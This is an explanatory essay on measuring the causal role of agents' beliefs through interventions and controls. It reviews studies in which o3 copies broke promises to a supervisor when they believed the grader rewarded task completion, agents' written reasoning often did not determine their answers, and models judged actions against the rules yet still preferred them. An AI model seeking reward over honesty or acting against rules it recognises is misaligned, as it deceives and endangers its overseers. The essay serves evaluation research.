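A more accurate belief can make an agent less successful. Suppose the manager thinks 20% of mornings are cold, when 80% are, and also mixes up the dial's two positions. They try to switch the heat off, switch it on by mistake, and get a comfortable room on 80% of mornings. If they correct only their belief about the weather, they try to switch the heat on, switch it off instead, and succeed on 20%. If they correct both beliefs, they succeed on 80% again. Learning the truth about the weather lowers their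 success rate by 60 percentage points if they still misread the dial, and raises it by 60 if they don't. The Shapley value of each correction is 0, although making either one alone lowers the success rate by 60 points.

### Running the test

To find out whether the refund agent's belief about the parcel led to the payment, a tester can take these steps:

1. Show that the belief is present. The agent's log is some evidence, but the tester should also check whether the agent relies on the belief elsewhere, for example by asking the courier to search for the parcel.
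2. Change the belief and keep everything else as fixed as possible. The tester could replace the courier's record with one that confirms delivery, then ask the agent other questions to see which of its beliefs have also changed.
3. Let the agent act again from the same starting state, including every later step and any replies from other agents.
4. Compare the outcomes over many runs, and include a control group with a harmless change of about the same size.

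The control matters because any edit can change an agent's behaviour. Suppose the agent pays on 90% of runs with the original record and on 10% with the edited one. If editing an irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the box, lowers that rate from 90% to 70%, then the new information about delivery accounts for about 60 points of the 80-point drop.

A belief can play a part in an outcome even if a test measures its effect as zero. In an example from Ramsey and colleagues, Alice wants to send some e-mail and to see her research assistant, and she believes she can do each at her office. She would still go if she lost just one of these beliefs, so each has an effect of zero by itself, like each vote in a 3–0 decision. A tester can detect their joint effect by changing both. People also ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which reason led Alice to go that day. Comparing outcomes can't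 identify that reason, because she goes to the office in either case.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested how far a model's behaviour depended on its beliefs about the *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers. They used saved versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of the same version on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos. One copy's documents implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and the other's implied the reverse. Both copies then faced a task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

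| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The documents described opposite preferences because changing one belief alone had not worked. In earlier trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that European law required a certain coding style. It inferred that the leaders would want to obey the law, and adopted the style. Højmark and colleagues call this *belief transfer*. They also checked the paired method on three models, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model was trying to please.

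Comparing two trained copies also works better here than comparing one copy with the original model. Both early copies broke the promise much less often than the early version did before it read any documents, probably because all the documents drew attention to honesty. Subtracting one copy's rate from the other's largely cancels out that shared effect. However, the two copies differ in their beliefs about both the grader and OpenAI's leaders, so the 78 points are the effect of reversing both beliefs, and the experiment can't separate their contributions.

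### Stated, readable and used beliefs

Researchers can look for a belief in an AI model's words, in its internal activity or in its choices. These can give different answers.

| Kind of belief | Evidence for it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | The model writes it down | Whether the model reached its decision in some other way |
| Readable | A separate program can predict it from the model's internal activity | Whether the model makes any use of this information |
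| Used | Changing it changes what the model does | Whether the change also altered something else |

A program called a *probe* may detect a fact in a model's internal activity even if that fact has no effect on the model's decision. Similarly, an engineer could work out the temperature by measuring a metal pipe, which gets slightly longer in warm weather, even if the boiler's controller doesn't use that measurement. Only an intervention can show that the model uses a fact the probe detects.

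### Rewriting a step of the reasoning

Many AI agents write out their reasoning before they answer. *Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) tested whether the answer depends on this text. After an agent based on GPT-4o answered a question, another program reversed the logic of the agent's first reasoning step. The agent continued from the altered step, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated how similar the new answer was to the old one. If the answer stayed nearly the same despite a substantial contradiction, the study counted the reasoning as not having determined the answer.

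| Subject | Answer stayed nearly the same |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | 92% |
| Science | 96% |
| Mathematics and logic | 20% |

In one case, the first step was altered to say that people do not cause global warming, but the agent's final answer was almost identical to the original. Khanzadeh concludes that such reasoning is often "theater", written to explain an answer the agent has already reached by other means.

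That conclusion goes further than the results support. The agent often identified the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original answer, and its later reasoning might have been essential to that recovery. The experiment also changed only a stated belief. The agent had learned the facts about global warming in training, and one false sentence did not erase them. The results for mathematics fit this explanation, because an agent is less likely to have memorized the answer to a particular sum and has more need to work it out step by step.

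A tester could learn more by also altering the later steps, so that the agent can't repair the error, and by rerunning some questions unaltered to see how often the answer changes by chance. The size of the study is also unclear. The paper mentions 500 questions in one place and 30 audited reasoning traces in another, and the percentages for the three subjects can't all come from 30 traces.

### Removing an internal representation and replaying the game

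Changing a model's internal activity can get closer to the beliefs it uses. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had pairs of small AI models play simple ten-round games in which each player chose A or B every round. In some games, the players first exchanged one-sentence messages, which were free to send and not binding. Across four models and four games, players changed their action from one round to the next 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them.

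The researchers then looked for a part of the models' internal activity that might explain this. They used the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player scores more by choosing B whatever the other does, but both score more if both choose A than if both choose B. The experiment had four stages:

1. Record the model's internal activity after messages that proposed mutual benefit and after messages that put the sender's own score first.
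2. Subtract the average activity for one kind of message from the average for the other. The researchers balanced the two sets so that the partner's previous action would not explain the difference.
3. Remove this component from the model's activity every time it chooses an action, but leave it in place when the model writes a message.
4. Play all ten rounds again, and compare each game with an unaltered one that has the same setting and the same random seed.

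Replaying the whole game matters because changing one action affects the partner's next move, which then affects the model's later choices. Testing a single choice would miss these effects.

The researchers repeated the procedure at 14 stages of the models' processing, with 60 pairs of games at each. Removing the component raised Qwen 2.5 7B's rate of switching from 6.0% to 70.0% at the stage with the largest effect, and Falcon 3 7B's by as much as 58 percentage points. Removal had no clear effect at the earlier stages. Qwen kept changing which option it picked, but it was not choosing at random. On average, it was about as sure of each choice as someone who picks one option with 97% probability. It had behaved much the same way in Prisoner's Dilemma games without messages, where it switched 85.2% of the time.

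This is good evidence that the two models use the component, but weaker evidence that the component is a belief about the partner's intentions. Messages about mutual benefit also tend to favour action A, so the component could just represent "choose A". Lorè and colleagues did not remove a random component of the same size for comparison, so some of the effect might come from disturbing the model at a sensitive stage.

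### Correct judgements that do not govern actions

A belief can be stated, readable and correct but still have little influence on what a model does. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Says Block, Still Acts*, gave three mid-sized open models tasks in a simulated workplace with written rules. For each situation, they asked the model to judge whether to allow or block a proposed action and, separately, to choose what to do next from a list that included the same action.

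The main test used 60 situations where the action was possible but against the rules. The table shows how often each model correctly judged that the action should not be taken but still preferred it to the alternatives.

| Model | Judged "block" but preferred the action |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 16 of 60 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35 of 60 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 60 of 60 |

The models' activity still contained information about rule-breaking when they moved from judging to acting, which is evidence against the explanation that they lost track of the rule. A probe trained to recognize rule-breaking from their activity while they judged could also recognize it, with some errors, from their activity while they chose.

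The researchers then altered the models' internal activity in ways that strongly pushed their judgement towards "block". In the main comparison, these changes had less than 4% as much effect on the preferred action as changes aimed directly at the action. But a written "block" verdict supplied from outside strongly shifted the preferred action in all three models. The models could therefore respond to a safety judgement given as text, but the internal activity behind their own judgement had little effect on which action they preferred.

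These figures describe which listed actions the models preferred, not actions they carried out, and stronger models may behave differently. They still show why a safety evaluation should both ask a model whether an action is allowed and test whether changing that judgement changes the model's action.

### The beliefs people cite

When people explain behaviour, they choose a few beliefs to mention from the many that an agent has. Ying, Hillel and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Attribution as Mental Explanation*, studied this choice with short animations of a player searching boxes for keys to reach a treasure chest. For each of 18 scenes, 41 people ranked three statements about the player's beliefs by how likely they would be to use each one to describe what the player believed. The researchers compared the average rankings with several possible rules:

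| Rule for ranking the statements | Correlation with people's rankings |
|---|---|
| Accuracy: how likely the statement is to be true | 0.36 |
| Informativity: how much it would tell a listener who can see the scene | 0.43 |
| Accuracy and informativity together | 0.68 |
| Causal relevance to the player's actions | 0.81 |

Adding accuracy and informativity to causal relevance raised the correlation only to 0.82. The comparison is somewhat unfair to accuracy, because the researchers chose only plausible statements. Causal relevance and the combination of accuracy and informativity also gave similar rankings in many scenes.

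The measure of causal relevance has three ingredients. *Necessity* is the chance that the player would have acted differently without the belief. *Sufficiency* is the chance that the player would have acted the same way with it. *Normality* is how likely the player was to have the belief in the first place, given what had happened so far. Leaving out two fitted exponents, the formula is

causal relevance = [(1 − normality) × necessity] × [normality × sufficiency]

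Suppose a player opens box 2, finds it empty, and walks to box 1 to look for a blue key. The player believes that box 2 is empty and that the key is in box 1. Removing either belief would change the action, so the two have equally large effects. But anyone who had just looked into box 2 would know it was empty, so that belief has a normality of 1 and a causal relevance of (1 − 1) × necessity × sufficiency = 0. If the belief about box 1 has a normality of 0.5, and its necessity and sufficiency are both 0.9, its causal relevance is 0.45 × 0.45, or about 0.20.

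People therefore have good reason to say "she thought the key was in box 1", because that is the part a listener could not have guessed. But a good explanation can leave out the largest cause if the listener would take it for granted. An accident report that blames one mistaken belief may be helpful as an explanation but a poor guide to how much difference that belief made compared with the agent's goal, tools or other beliefs.

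### Do single beliefs have separate effects?

Holists about belief claim that beliefs work only as a whole, so no single belief has an effect of its own. Ramsey and colleagues illustrated this objection with a small neural network they trained to say whether 16 statements, such as "Dogs have fur", were true or false. Every answer drew on many of the network's connections, and each connection helped store many statements. They argued that it makes no sense to ask whether the network's representation of a particular statement caused an answer, because no separate part of the network represents that statement.

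Ramsey and colleagues then trained a second network on the same 16 statements and one more. The two networks differed in many places, and none of these differences was the extra belief. They claimed only that if human memory works this way, beliefs as we ordinarily think of them do not exist.

Egan replies that a cause doesn't have to be a separate part at every level of description. Geneticists say a gene causes sickle cell anaemia, even though the gene's chemical structure may have no distinct role in the laws of biochemistry. A belief spread across a network could be a cause in the same way, and training can change it.

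Measurement can proceed before this debate is settled. The two networks are complete, specified systems, so a tester can ask both the same questions and count how often their answers differ. That difference is the effect of adding the extra statement to the training. It may include changes to other answers, because what a network learns from one statement can affect how it judges others. For example, the first network correctly accepted "Cats have legs", which was not among its training statements. The tester should also train several pairs, since two networks can differ just because they started from different random settings.

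The late version of o3 provides a larger example. Measuring the 78-point contrast between its two copies didn't require finding the belief about the grader inside the model. The holist objection is a good reason to doubt that a belief has the same share of the credit for an outcome whatever else the agent believes. But it doesn't undermine the contrast, provided the report describes both systems and doesn't attribute the whole difference to one sentence.

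### Replacing the goal

A tester can compare whole systems with different goals in the same way. In *Control*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, tsvibt (2022) imagines replacing an agent's *utility function*, which specifies how much it values each outcome, with a completely different one. The new agent would think about different things and bring about different results, but its decision-making machinery would be organized in much the same way. On this view, the machinery determines how far the agent pushes the world in the direction set by its goal.

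Suppose a house would sell for $300,000 without AI. A strong negotiating program can move the price by $20,000 in its client's favour, and a weak one can move it by $2,000.

| Program | Price when it works for the buyer | Price when it works for the seller | Effect of replacing the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | $280,000 | $320,000 | $40,000 |
| Weak | $298,000 | $302,000 | $4,000 |

The same change of goal has ten times the effect in the strong program, so the goal and the machinery interact, like the refund firm's model and prompt. Replacing the goal also doesn't reduce the strong program's capacity. A seller who looked only at the final price might think the program had become helpful and forget that it could still cost them $20,000 if somebody changed its goal back.

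The essay presents this as a way of thinking about control and reports no experiment. In practice, some machinery may suit only one goal. If the strong program had practised only as a buyer, it might move the price by only $5,000 when acting for a seller. A tester can check for this by changing the goal, leaving the rest of the program alone and running the negotiations again.
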